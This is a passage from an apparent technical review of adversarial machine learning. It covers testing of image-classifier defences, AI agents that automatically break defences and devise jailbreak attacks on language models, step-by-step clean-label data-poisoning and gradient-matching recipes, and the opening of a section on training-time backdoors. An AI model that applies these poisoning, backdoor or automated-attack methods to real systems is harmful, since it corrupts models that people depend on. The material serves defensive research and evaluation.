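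They reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that an attacker needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary resistance to noise. They took a natural image x_t of another class and searched within the budget for an image x' with the same logits:

$$\min_{x'} \; \|z(x') - z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught only 17% of the images. A version of the detector with ten kinds of noise caught 10%, because running more tests requires looser thresholds to avoid rejecting too many natural images. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged the new objective over the noise, the detector caught none of the adversarial images but still rejected some natural ones.

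### Consistent losses and simple attacks

Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. Cross-entropy is not consistent against this detector, because an attacker with a perfect optimiser would find the image on which the network is most confidently wrong, and the detector would reject it. Running PGD for longer could even make the attack worse. Cross-entropy was consistent against k-WTA, but its gradient was misleading. An evaluator has to know which problem they have, because a better optimiser fixes only the second.

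The logit-matching attack is also limited, because earlier work found that matching another class's logits is hard on adversarially trained networks. Its failure against such a network would therefore be weak evidence of robustness.

Other defences in the study failed for more ordinary reasons. The results below are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 unless the table gives another setting.

| Defence | Original evidence | Why the attacks struggled | Result of the new attack |
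|---|---|---|---|
| Several networks combined by an error-correcting code | 57% accuracy | A chain of logarithms and exponentials made the gradients numerically unstable | Under 5% accuracy |
| A replacement for the usual training loss | 24% accuracy | One logit was near 0 and the rest near −200 | Under 0.5% accuracy |
| A classifier that models how each class generates images | Large budgets didn't reduce accuracy to 0% | The attack had to balance four terms | 100% success, including against the detector |
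| Compression with a sparse Fourier transform | Over 75% accuracy on MNIST with 55 changed pixels | The attacks ignored the compression | Typically succeeds with about 15 changed pixels |

The Fourier defence's claim was already implausible because Jacobsen and colleagues had changed what people saw in MNIST digits by altering about 25 pixels. Once the attack included the compression, fooling the defended network took no more changes than fooling an undefended one.

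Tramèr and colleagues consistently used simpler attacks than those in the original papers. They started with plain gradient descent and added complications only when it failed, because it is easier to find out why a simple attack isn't working. The classifier in the third row combines three networks, four scores, random sampling and a detector. Only one of the scores differed much between classes, and attacking it alone reduced accuracy to below 5%. They then fooled the classifier and detector together by matching the internal features of a natural image from another class.

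Because of its random sampling, the same defence also misclassified unaltered images 5% to 10% of the time, even ones it had just labelled correctly. An attacker could keep submitting the same image until the defence misclassified it.

### A checklist for testing a defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 guidelines by Carlini and colleagues, includes a checklist. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) picks out three of its items: using adaptive attacks, using several different attacks, and checking that each has converged. The failures above suggest a somewhat longer list.

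- Stay inside the defence's stated threat model, and choose attacks that suit it. The tests of k-WTA included attacks that minimise the L_2 norm, although the claim concerned L_infinity.
- Attack the whole defence, including any preprocessing. If one part stops the gradient, use BPDA or EOT for that part. If only one component matters, try attacking it alone, then check the images on the complete defence.
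- Run each attack until it stops improving, from several starting points. One of the thirteen papers used ten steps of ε/10, which can move a pixel value by ε in total. A value that starts at one edge of the allowed range needs to move by 2ε to reach the other.
- Use attacks that work differently, including one that doesn't need gradients. Three variants of PGD are likely to fail for the same reason.
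- Count an image as correctly classified only if the model gets it right under every attack. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 images out of 100, with 10 in common. Each leaves an accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can try both leaves 30%.
- For a detector, report the share of adversarial images it catches and the share of natural images it wrongly rejects. A detector that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. Even with a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a website where one upload in 1,000 is adversarial would have about 55 false alarms for every attack it caught.
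- Look for hardness inversion, in which a stronger attacker appears to do worse than a weaker one.

The scoring rule can noticeably change the measured accuracy. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports several attacks on a range of CIFAR-10 defences. One defence kept 51.07% accuracy under the strongest single attack, but 49.73% when each image was scored by its worst result across the attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, reduced its accuracy to 48.10%.

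Hardness inversion is a sign of a bad attack because a stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one. Athalye and colleagues list several forms. A single-step attack may beat one with many steps, or a black-box attack may beat a white-box one. Trying 100,000 random points may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks found none. A larger perturbation budget may not increase the success rate, or accuracy may stay above 0% when the attacker can change the image without limit.

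The paper on error-correcting codes reported almost 40% accuracy at an L_infinity budget of 0.5. That budget allows an attacker to turn every image grey, so accuracy should have fallen to the level of guessing or below. The paper nevertheless concluded that gradient masking wasn't involved, because accuracy fell steeply as the budget grew.

Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw no clear warning signs in *The Odds are Odd*, partly because the paper reported little besides detection rates. A single successful attack can refute a robustness claim, so the defender has to argue that no attack can succeed.

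### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Designing a new attack for every defence takes a lot of expert time, and two experts may get different results. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, is a fixed set of four attacks that users don't have to tune:

- Untargeted Auto-PGD raises the cross-entropy loss. It works like PGD but chooses its own step sizes as it goes.
- Targeted Auto-PGD aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss called the difference of logits ratio.
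- The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
- Square Attack is a black-box attack. It makes random changes to square regions of the image and keeps those that help, using only the model's output scores.

The ratio loss handles extreme logits. In its basic form, it divides the correct label's lead over the runner-up by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. For logits of 10, 4 and 2, this gives 6/8, or 0.75. If a defence multiplies all its logits by 20, the ratio is still 0.75, but the cross-entropy gradient then depends on probabilities of around e⁻¹²⁰, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Square Attack is used for cases where no gradient is useful.

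*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes AutoAttack as the current standard tool and notes that it has been run on more than 50 models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites the criticism that AutoAttack's changes to images are easy to detect. This matters little for a classifier that has to label every image, but it makes AutoAttack a poor test of a detector.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses AutoAttack to compare models. Its maintainers argue that a standard test can estimate robustness accurately in most cases if the leaderboard restricts which models may enter. A model should generally have nonzero gradients, and it should use no randomness and run no optimisation loop when it classifies an image. These rules closely match the three causes of obfuscated gradients. The maintainers set them because, they say, defences that break them often hinder gradient attacks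 without adding much robustness, but they make an exception for defences with proofs.

As of April 2026, the leading model on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at an L_infinity budget of 8/255 was the 2024 network by Bartoldson and colleagues, with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images. They estimated the ceiling on robust accuracy at about 90%. The leaderboard also lists a version of Mądry and colleagues' network at 44.04%, only slightly below the 45.8% they reported in 2017, despite years of stronger attacks.

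### What a fixed set of attacks can miss

The model in second place shows a weakness of AutoAttack. MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and removes small deviations of its activations from their average. Like rounding, this leaves no gradient wherever it acts. RobustBench lists the best known attack on each model alongside the AutoAttack result:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known attack |
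|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues' network | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| An earlier network, from 2023 | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| The 2023 network with MeanSparse | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse seems to raise one network's accuracy by 1.6 points and the other's by 1.0. When the attacker uses BPDA, it instead appears to lower their accuracy by 0.6 and 2.1 points. Another entry, built on an adversarially trained network, fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluator attacked the original network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. A version of k-WTA fell from 18.50% to 7.40% with more restarts of attacks already in AutoAttack.

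The gap can be much larger. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) retested a defence that combines predictions from several layers and image resolutions. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack using only existing techniques succeeded more than 85% of the time. The paper also warns that adaptive attacks can have bugs. An evaluator can guard against false successes by checking that every altered image is within the budget and that the unmodified defence misclassifies it, but a bug that makes the attack too weak is harder to notice.

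RobustBench accepts adaptive attacks from outsiders and ranks models by their lowest known accuracy under attack. AutoAttack can warn users when its accuracy estimate may be too high. But a leaderboard for small perturbations doesn't cover detectors that may reject an image, or attackers who exceed the perturbation budget.

Patches, for example, need separate tests. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* compared 11 defences on 94,000 images containing 94 patches made with 13 attack methods. The attacked systems had to find people in photographs. The study scored them by average precision, which is higher when a system finds more people with fewer false alarms. Without a defence, their scores averaged 30.74 out of 100.

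NAPGuard was the best defence at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, protected the system best. An evaluator should therefore measure whether the system still detects the person rather than how well the defence locates the patch. Across the systems and patches, NutNet's average score was 76.53 and its worst was 55.79. Jedi's average was 58.85, but its worst was 18.96.

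That comparison used patches designed without regard to the defences. The study then tried adaptive attacks. It attributes PAD's resistance partly to a complex model that makes gradients hard to optimise, and DIFFender's to the randomness of its image generator. Athalye and colleagues developed BPDA and EOT for these conditions, and unless the attacks handled them properly, the apparent robustness could be gradient masking. The study's explanation for Jedi is more convincing, because Jedi looks for a property that a patch needs to work. But Jedi's worst score against ordinary patches was 18.96, so an attacker might not need an adaptive attack.

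### Why evaluation is getting harder

Robustness is relatively easy to evaluate in image classifiers. The threat model is a numerical limit such as 8/255, success means a wrong label, and anyone with the model can repeat the test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that research on language models lacks all three advantages. There is no agreed limit on what an attacker may write, and whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement. Companies also change their models without notice, so a researcher may be unable to repeat an earlier experiment.

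Researchers often use another language model to judge the answers, which can overestimate a defence in a new way. If the defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, it will block most of the answers the judge would label harmful and get a nearly perfect score. Harmful answers that both models fail to detect don't lower the score. A defence can also score well by refusing everything, so evaluators have to measure usefulness too, which no single test set does.

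Rando and colleagues consider the objection that the problems have become harder because researchers are finally studying realistic ones. They agree that showing a real vulnerability is valuable even when nobody can measure it exactly. But to make scientific progress, they recommend studying narrow, well-defined problems, like that of small perturbations to images.

Automated testing has also worked less well for language-model defences. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues observed that human experts still regularly succeeded where automated attacks had failed.

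### Can AI agents design the attacks?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's failures support this conclusion for any fixed procedure, but not for an AI agent that can read a defence's code, write an attack and revise it after a failure.

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could do this work. They narrowed more than 600,000 papers down to 211 distinct image defences with public code. Most of the code still wouldn't run after a few hours of effort, which left 51 working implementations. They added 24 more from a course that had rewritten known defences to be easy to analyse.

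The agent gets the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a standard L_infinity budget. Carlini, Rando and colleagues split the task into four steps:

1. Get the defence to run on an image and return probabilities.
2. Make it differentiable, replacing any step that blocks the gradient.
3. Try the fast gradient sign method, to check that the gradient is useful.
4. Extend this to an attack with many steps.

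The best agent on real code, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences, the second for 22 and the third for 13. It broke 11, or about 21%. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 6 of the real defences but 18 of the 24 course exercises. The cost per defence ranged from $0.51 to $3.74, depending on the model.

Some failures were ordinary software problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that version didn't have. Other failures involved gradient masking. One agent replaced a step that blocked the gradient with a made-up gradient unrelated to that step. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the agents never found the right fix.

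In this benchmark, a defence counts as broken if the attack leaves less than half of its ordinary accuracy, whether or not that refutes its inventors' claim. An adversarially trained network with 87% ordinary accuracy and an honestly reported 40% under attack would count as broken, but the same network would not if its inventors had claimed 80% under attack and it turned out to have 50%. Some of the defences may also have fallen to standard attacks that needed no adaptation, and the models' training data may have included descriptions of published attacks. Those descriptions probably helped little, since giving an agent the paper that described a successful attack didn't significantly improve its results.

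In a later version of *AutoAdvExBench*, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and several agents together broke 37% of them and 87% of the exercises. The 2020 conclusion therefore no longer holds as a general rule, although people had divided the task into steps for the agents. These figures underestimate what agents can do now, because the models date from 2025 and newer ones are much better at long programming tasks.

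*Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents working without human help devised attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. It proposes that every new defence should at least be tested against this kind of automated research.

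## Training images with small changes and correct labels

The attacks so far start from a trained model. An attacker who can get images into the training data can instead teach the model a mistake. The attacker then doesn't have to alter the input at test time, which is useful when they can't control it. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of face recognition at a staffed security desk, where a visitor can't easily wear a disguise.

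The crudest method is to add a copy of the target image with the wrong label, but anyone who checks the labels can catch this. In clean-label poisoning, every altered image has a label that a person would call correct. A limit on the size of the change therefore has a clearer purpose here than it usually has at test time, where Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of an attacker who had to make an undetectable change. The limit is still stricter than necessary, because a reviewer normally sees only the altered image, so a visible change doesn't expose the attack if the label looks right and nothing seems suspicious.

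### Feature collision

Builders with little data often take a network that someone else has trained, keep all its layers fixed except the last, and train only that layer for their own task. This is called transfer learning. Suppose that an attacker knows the fixed layers and wants the new model to label a particular photograph t of a fish as a dog. The attacker starts from a photograph b of a dog, the base image, and looks for a poison p:

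$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\varphi(x)-\varphi(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

Here φ is the latent representation in the last hidden layer. The first term moves the poison image towards the target in that representation, and the second keeps its pixels close to those of the base image. Without the second term, the fish photograph itself would be an optimal solution, but a reviewer would label it "fish".

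Shafahi and colleagues alternate between the two terms. They take a gradient step of size λ towards the target's representation, which gives an image x̂, and then pull the pixels back towards the base:

$$x = \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, b}{1+\lambda\beta}$$

If λβ is 0.25 and the gradient step has raised a pixel from its base value of 100 to 110, this lowers it to 108.

The poison is an adversarial example because a model trained on clean data would classify it as a fish. But the reviewer labels it "dog", so training moves the boundary between the classes until the poison's representation is on the dog side. The unaltered target has nearly the same representation, so it usually ends up on the dog side too.

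Shafahi and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish plus one poison, and repeated this with each of 1,099 test photographs as the target. The attack succeeded every time, even when they limited the change to 2 of the 255 brightness steps. Accuracy on the test set fell by only 0.2 points on average, from 99.5%, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have revealed the attack. However, the task favoured the attack because the last layer had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit every image, including the poison.

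A single poison failed when the builder retrained all the layers, because retraining changed the earlier layers, and with them the φ that the attacker had optimised against. The poison's representation moved back among the other images of its class, while the target's stayed where it was. Shafahi and colleagues therefore made 50 poisons from different base images and blended the target into each at 30% opacity. This made a small CIFAR-10 network label a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time. The poisons had correct labels, but blending can change a pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost ten times the usual perturbation limit of 8/255.

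Later attacks were designed to depend less on one network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable when the attacker knows the model. For cases where the attacker doesn't, it optimises poisons against several networks at once. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) explains that several poisons can also surround the target in the latent representation, so that a boundary that includes the poisons also includes the target.

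### Gradient matching

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, targeted the training process instead of a fixed representation. Let x^t be the target image and y^adv the label the attacker wants for it. The attacker's loss is L(θ, x^t, y^adv). If the attacker could add the mislabelled target to the training data, training would lower this loss directly. Since they can't, they look for small changes to correctly labelled images that push the parameters in the same direction. Write g_adv for the gradient of the attacker's loss with respect to θ, and g_p for the sum of the poisons' training gradients. The attacker minimises

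$$B = 1 - \frac{\langle g_{adv},\, g_p\rangle}{\|g_{adv}\|\,\|g_p\|}$$

which is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

This helps because a step the builder takes to lower the training loss can also lower the attacker's loss. If the builder takes a step of size α against the gradient g of the training loss, the attacker's loss changes by about −α⟨g_adv, g⟩, where g_adv is the gradient of the attacker's loss. For example, if g_adv is (3, 4), g is (2, 0) and α is 0.01, the attacker's loss falls by about 0.06.

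However, g includes the clean images, which usually raise the attacker's loss. Geiping and colleagues measured the alignment during training and found that clean images had this effect after an early phase, but that the average alignment stayed positive throughout when the poisons were included. Their proof that the attacker's loss falls assumes positive alignment and small enough steps. The attacker optimises the alignment for only one trained network, and the evidence that the effect carries over to a new network with different starting parameters is experimental.

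The attack works as follows:

1. Obtain a network trained on clean data, and choose some training images that already have the label wanted for the target.
2. Add random changes within the budget.
3. Shift, crop and flip the images at random, as the builder probably will during training.
4. Adjust the pixels to lower B, and cut back any change that exceeds the budget.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 250 rounds. Restart from new random changes, eight times in all, and keep the set with the lowest B.

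The random transformations in step 3 make the attack more successful when the builder also uses them. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 32.5% of the time when only the builder used them and 91.25% of the time when both the builder and the attacker did.

| Attack | Training | Share poisoned | Limit on the change | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Last layer only, dogs and fish | 0.06% (1 image) | 2/255 | 100% |
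| Feature collision with blending | All layers, CIFAR-10 | 0.1% (50 images) | 30% opacity, plus the pixel penalty | About 60% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch, CIFAR-10 | 1% (500 images) | 16/255 | 90% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch, ImageNet | 0.05% | 8/255 | 80% |

Gradient matching was also quick. Poisoning ImageNet took less than four hours on a graphics processor, while Geiping and colleagues estimated more than 500 days for MetaPoison, an earlier method that approximates the bilevel problem by running a few training steps. They also tested the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a service whose models outsiders can't inspect. With 0.1% of ImageNet poisoned and a larger budget of 32/255, the model gave the target the attacker's chosen label in one of five runs. In the other four, that label was among the model's five most likely answers.

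### Making images useless for training

Some people want to lower a model's accuracy in general. They may be trying to stop companies from training on photographs collected from the web without consent. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed adding noise that makes the training loss smaller:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

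This is the formula for adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The method for making the noise alternates between training a network for a few steps and using PGD to lower the loss on each image instead of raising it, until the network makes few errors.

The noise can be the same for every image in a class. If every photograph of a dog has the same faint pattern, a network can learn the pattern and ignore the dog. The noise can also differ from image to image, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a network then learns little from the images because their loss is already close to zero. Adding noise to all CIFAR-10 training images, with a budget of 8/255, reduced accuracy on unaltered test images from 94.8% to 19.9% when the noise differed between images and from 95.0% to 16.4% when it was the same within each class.

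The effect nearly disappears when part of the data stays clean. With individual noise on 80% of the images, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% for a network trained only on the clean 20%. The network learned little from the protected images but could still learn from the others.

This may be enough for someone who only wants to protect their own photographs. Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training photographs of 50 people in a dataset that also contained 10,525 others. A classifier trained on this dataset recognised the 50 people in only 16% of their unaltered photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. But a system that decides whether two photographs show the same person still worked well on the protected people, because it had learned from the other photographs how to compare faces.

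Raising the loss can do even more damage. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) replaced the bilevel problem with an ordinary test-time attack. They used PGD to perturb each training image so that a network trained on clean data misclassified it, kept the original labels, and trained new networks on the results. With a budget of 8/255, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 94.6% to 6.3%, below the 10% expected from guessing. Random noise of the same size lowered it only to 90.5%.

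Huang and colleagues had tried the same idea with 20 steps of PGD and concluded that it didn't prevent learning. Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps and included random transformations, which may explain the difference. On ImageNet, pushing every image of a class towards the same wrong class worked best, and reduced accuracy from 66.6% to 1.5%. These poisons also do little harm when the builder has enough clean data. When 10% of CIFAR-10 was clean, adding the poisoned 90% improved accuracy from 82.3% to 85.3%.

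The networks had low accuracy even though they had learned their training images. They labelled 99.99% of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images correctly, but a typical one recognised only about 6% of the same images without the changes.

### What a network learns from an adversarial change

Confusion alone would not obviously explain why the network's accuracy fell below the level of guessing. Fowl and colleagues explained the result with an earlier experiment from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

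Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is non-robust if an attacker can make that average negative with allowed changes:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] > 0 \quad \text{but} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

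Suppose a faint texture measurement f(x) averages 0.3 in cats, labeled y = 1, and −0.3 in dogs, labeled y = −1. An attacker who can shift the measurement by 0.5 within the budget lowers the average of y·f(x) from 0.3 to −0.2.

To test whether networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training image, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and gave it the new label. A photograph of a dog might now be labelled "cat", although people still saw a dog. A new network trained on these apparently mislabelled images correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test photographs.

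In a stricter version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If all the dogs have the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dogs will label real dogs as cats. The new network was still right 43.7% of the time, so the small changes must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats and help identify them.

Fowl and colleagues' poisons use the same patterns with the opposite labels. A dog altered towards "cat" keeps the label "dog", so the network learns that faint cat patterns mean "dog" and then calls real cats dogs. The poisoned networks did confuse the classes that the attack had paired. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the poisons with the classes that the attack had pushed them towards, accuracy rose from 6.3% to 75.7%. A builder can't easily use this relabelling as a defence, because finding those classes requires the network that made the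 poisons.

The main objection is that not every adversarial example works this way. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that exploit flaws in one classifier instead of patterns in the data. They don't transfer to other networks, and a new network trained on them doesn't learn to classify real images well. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that models will stay vulnerable as long as they use non-robust features, even if there are other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also distinguishes both kinds of example and describes the flaws as blind spots of a particular set of weights.

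If the title of Ilyas and colleagues' paper is a claim about all adversarial examples, the objection refutes that claim, but it does not refute their experiment. The objection also suggests a limit on poisoning, because a change that exploits one network's blind spot should have little effect on a network trained later from a different starting point.

### How success depends on the setting and the target

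The high success rates in early papers came from favourable settings. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild et al., 2021) tested attacks under one common set of conditions and found that many success rates fell sharply. Geiping and colleagues reproduce some of the results for CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch, with 1% of the images poisoned and a perturbation budget of 8/255. Feature collision succeeded in 0% to 3% of trials, depending on the network, and three other older attacks never exceeded 4%.

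Gradient matching succeeded 45% of the time on the kind of network used to make the poisons. This was half its rate in Geiping and colleagues' own test, which used a budget of 16/255. On VGG11, a different design, it succeeded 8% of the time. Making the poisons with six networks, two of them VGG11, raised the rate on VGG11 to 35%.

An attacker who knows the fixed layers may still do much worse than in the test with dogs and fish. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) gave the attacker this knowledge and 500 poisons on CIFAR-10, but feature collision succeeded in only 15% to 35% of trials.

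Average success rates also hide large differences between targets. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradient matching to try to make networks misclassify each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes as each of the nine other classes. Each attack was tested on eight networks. The average success rate was 78.9%, but 58.7% of the 900 attacks worked on all eight networks, while 17.4% worked less than 40% of the time.

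Xu and colleagues could partly predict which images were vulnerable without running an attack. They trained 100 clean networks for 40 epochs (passes through the data) and recorded how often each test image received the correct label during training. Poisoning succeeded 93.8% of the time on average for images that the networks had trouble classifying. For images that they classified reliably, the rate was as low as 47.3% for some wrong labels. Shafahi and colleagues had found a similar pattern, with success rates of 70% on unusual images of planes and 53% on random ones.

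A second measure depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. It is the size of the smallest single step against the gradient of the loss for that label on the target image that makes the clean network give that label. A larger step suggests a harder attack.

Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks on the hardest targets. This is a good test of whether an attack works in general, and it matters to an attacker who needs one particular image misclassified. But when the attacker can choose among many targets, the defender's worst case is the easiest target.

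### Defences that change the training

Adversarial training works well against small untargeted poisons because distance is symmetric. If a poison lies within 8/255 of the original image, the original also lies within 8/255 of the poison. A network that gives the correct label everywhere within 8/255 of the poison therefore labels the original correctly.

Adversarial training restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.0% against Fowl and colleagues' poisons, while the best of the other defences they tried reached only 24.6%. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.6%. Adversarial training usually lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy by about eight points even when the data is clean, so most of the gap between 83.0% and 94.6% is probably not due to the poisons. This clean-data drop is much larger on ImageNet, where Fowl and colleagues cite a fall from 76.1% to 47.9% for an adversarially trained network.

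This defence can fail if the poisoner's change is larger than the one the builder trains against, because the original image may then lie outside the ball around the poisoned image. A poisoner can also anticipate the defence. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) points out that Huang and colleagues' noise lowers the ordinary training loss but not the adversarial one. It proposes noise that keeps the loss low even after an adversarial change, which adds an inner maximisation to the two minimisations in their method.

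Differentially private training limits how much any one image can affect the model, by capping each gradient and adding random noise. Geiping and colleagues found that using it to reduce their attack's success below 15% lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than 20 percentage points.

### Finding the poisons

A builder could instead try to remove the poisoned images before training. Geiping and colleagues found that their poisoned images were spread through the latent representation much like clean ones, so outlier detection did little better than guessing.

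Han and colleagues give the defender more information. Their method, SAGE, needs a few images that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned. For CIFAR-10 they used 22: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 measures the similarity s_ij between each remaining image i and each confirmed image j. With g_j = 1 for a confirmed poison and 0 for a clean image, the image's score is

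$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\, g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

SAGE removes the image if the score is at least 0.5. The scale τ determines how much the closest matches dominate the score. Suppose τ is 13 and an image has a similarity of 0.8 to both poisons and 0.5 to all 20 clean images. The score is 0.83, so SAGE removes the image, even though there are ten times as many clean references as poisoned ones. If the image's similarity to the poisons were 0.6, the score would be 0.27 and SAGE would keep the image.

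With 500 gradient-matching poisons and a budget of 16/255, SAGE reduced the attack's success rate from 95% to 5%. On average, it removed 897 of the 50,000 images, including 480 of the poisons. EPIC, a method that needs no confirmed images, reached the same success rate but removed about 20,000 images. There were only 20 trials, so 5% means one successful attack.

Accuracy fell from 94.9% to 89.9%. Removing images is unlikely to be the cause, because accuracy fell almost as much with Deep k-NN, a filter that removed only 225. The networks trained after filtering may have differed in some other way. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, but the success rate of another attack still fell from 30% to 10%.

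Getting the two confirmed poisons may be the hardest part. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisons of this type. If 1% of the images are poisoned and an inspector catches 14% of the poisons, the inspector would have to check about 1,400 images on average to find two. Better forensic methods would reduce that number, and a builder investigating a known attack might already have examples.

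Han and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, but they suggest that an attacker could add an evasion term that keeps poisons away from a set of confirmed ones, or make the poisons more varied so that two examples give little information about the rest. The evasion term is harder to use because the attacker doesn't know which images the expert will confirm, but varying the poisons doesn't require that knowledge. Earlier detectors of adversarial examples also did well until someone optimised attacks against them, so SAGE's results don't yet show how it would do against an attacker who expected it.

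### Proving that no poison can work

A certificate would avoid this problem by covering every attack within the threat model. Certificates are much harder to obtain for attacks on training than for attacks at test time, when the parameters are fixed, because a poisoned image can affect every later update and therefore every parameter.

Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, write the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimisation problem. A variable s_i, which is either 0 or 1, records whether the attacker changes image i. For clean-label poisons with an L_infinity budget, the constraints are

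$$x_i - \varepsilon s_i \le \tilde{x}_i \le x_i + \varepsilon s_i, \qquad \sum_i s_i \le n$$

where x̃_i is the image used in training and n is the number of images the attacker may change. If s_i is 0, the image has to stay as it was. Further constraints describe every calculation and parameter update. Solving the problem completely gives the most damaging attack and proves that no other attack within the limits does worse damage.

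Earlier certificates used looser calculations at each training step. Their guarantees are valid, but these methods may fail to certify a model that is safe. The exact method doesn't have this weakness, but so far it works only for small linear models. Applying it to a neural network would require an extra yes-or-no variable for each hidden unit, for each image, at each step. With 100 hidden units, 100 images per step and 1,000 steps, there would be ten million of these variables, and the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

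The certificate also applies to only one set of starting parameters and one order of the data. A builder can fix both, so the guarantee still holds for the model they train, but retraining with a different random seed requires a new certificate.

### When the poisoner has to move first

Someone who adds protective noise to a photograph has to choose the noise before publishing the photograph. In their threat model, Huang and colleagues assume that the owner can't modify the data afterwards. A company that collects the photograph can keep it and try new training methods for years.

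Radiya-Dixit and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that the company has a decisive advantage, because the noise added to a photograph has to work against every later model, including models designed to resist it. A company that knows nothing about the noise can wait until better models make it ineffective. The photograph's owner can use improved noise on new photographs, but can't change copies that the company already has. For example, the noise in *Robust Unlearnable Examples* doesn't protect a photograph published a year earlier with noise that adversarial training can overcome.

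Someone who alters their images to protect their privacy must do so before a model is trained on them, whereas a test-time attacker can usually study a finished defence before acting. A malicious poisoner also has to act before training, but may need to corrupt only one training run. Privacy protection requires every future attempt to learn from the images to fail.

Artists who use similar tools to stop image generators from copying their style have the same problem. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested several popular tools and asked people to judge the imitations. They found that simple methods, such as upscaling the protected images, got around every tool.

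## Backdoors written into the training loss

Clean-label poisons usually make a model misclassify one chosen image, but a backdoor is reusable. The attacker picks a trigger, such as a sticker, and the trained model gives the label the attacker chose to almost any input that contains it.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays another firm to train a network. The user chooses the network's design, supplies the data, and accepts the result if it is accurate enough on test images the firm has never seen. A dishonest firm can't add a second network to detect the trigger, because the user would notice the change in design. The firm has to find weights that make the user's own network both classify images and detect the trigger.

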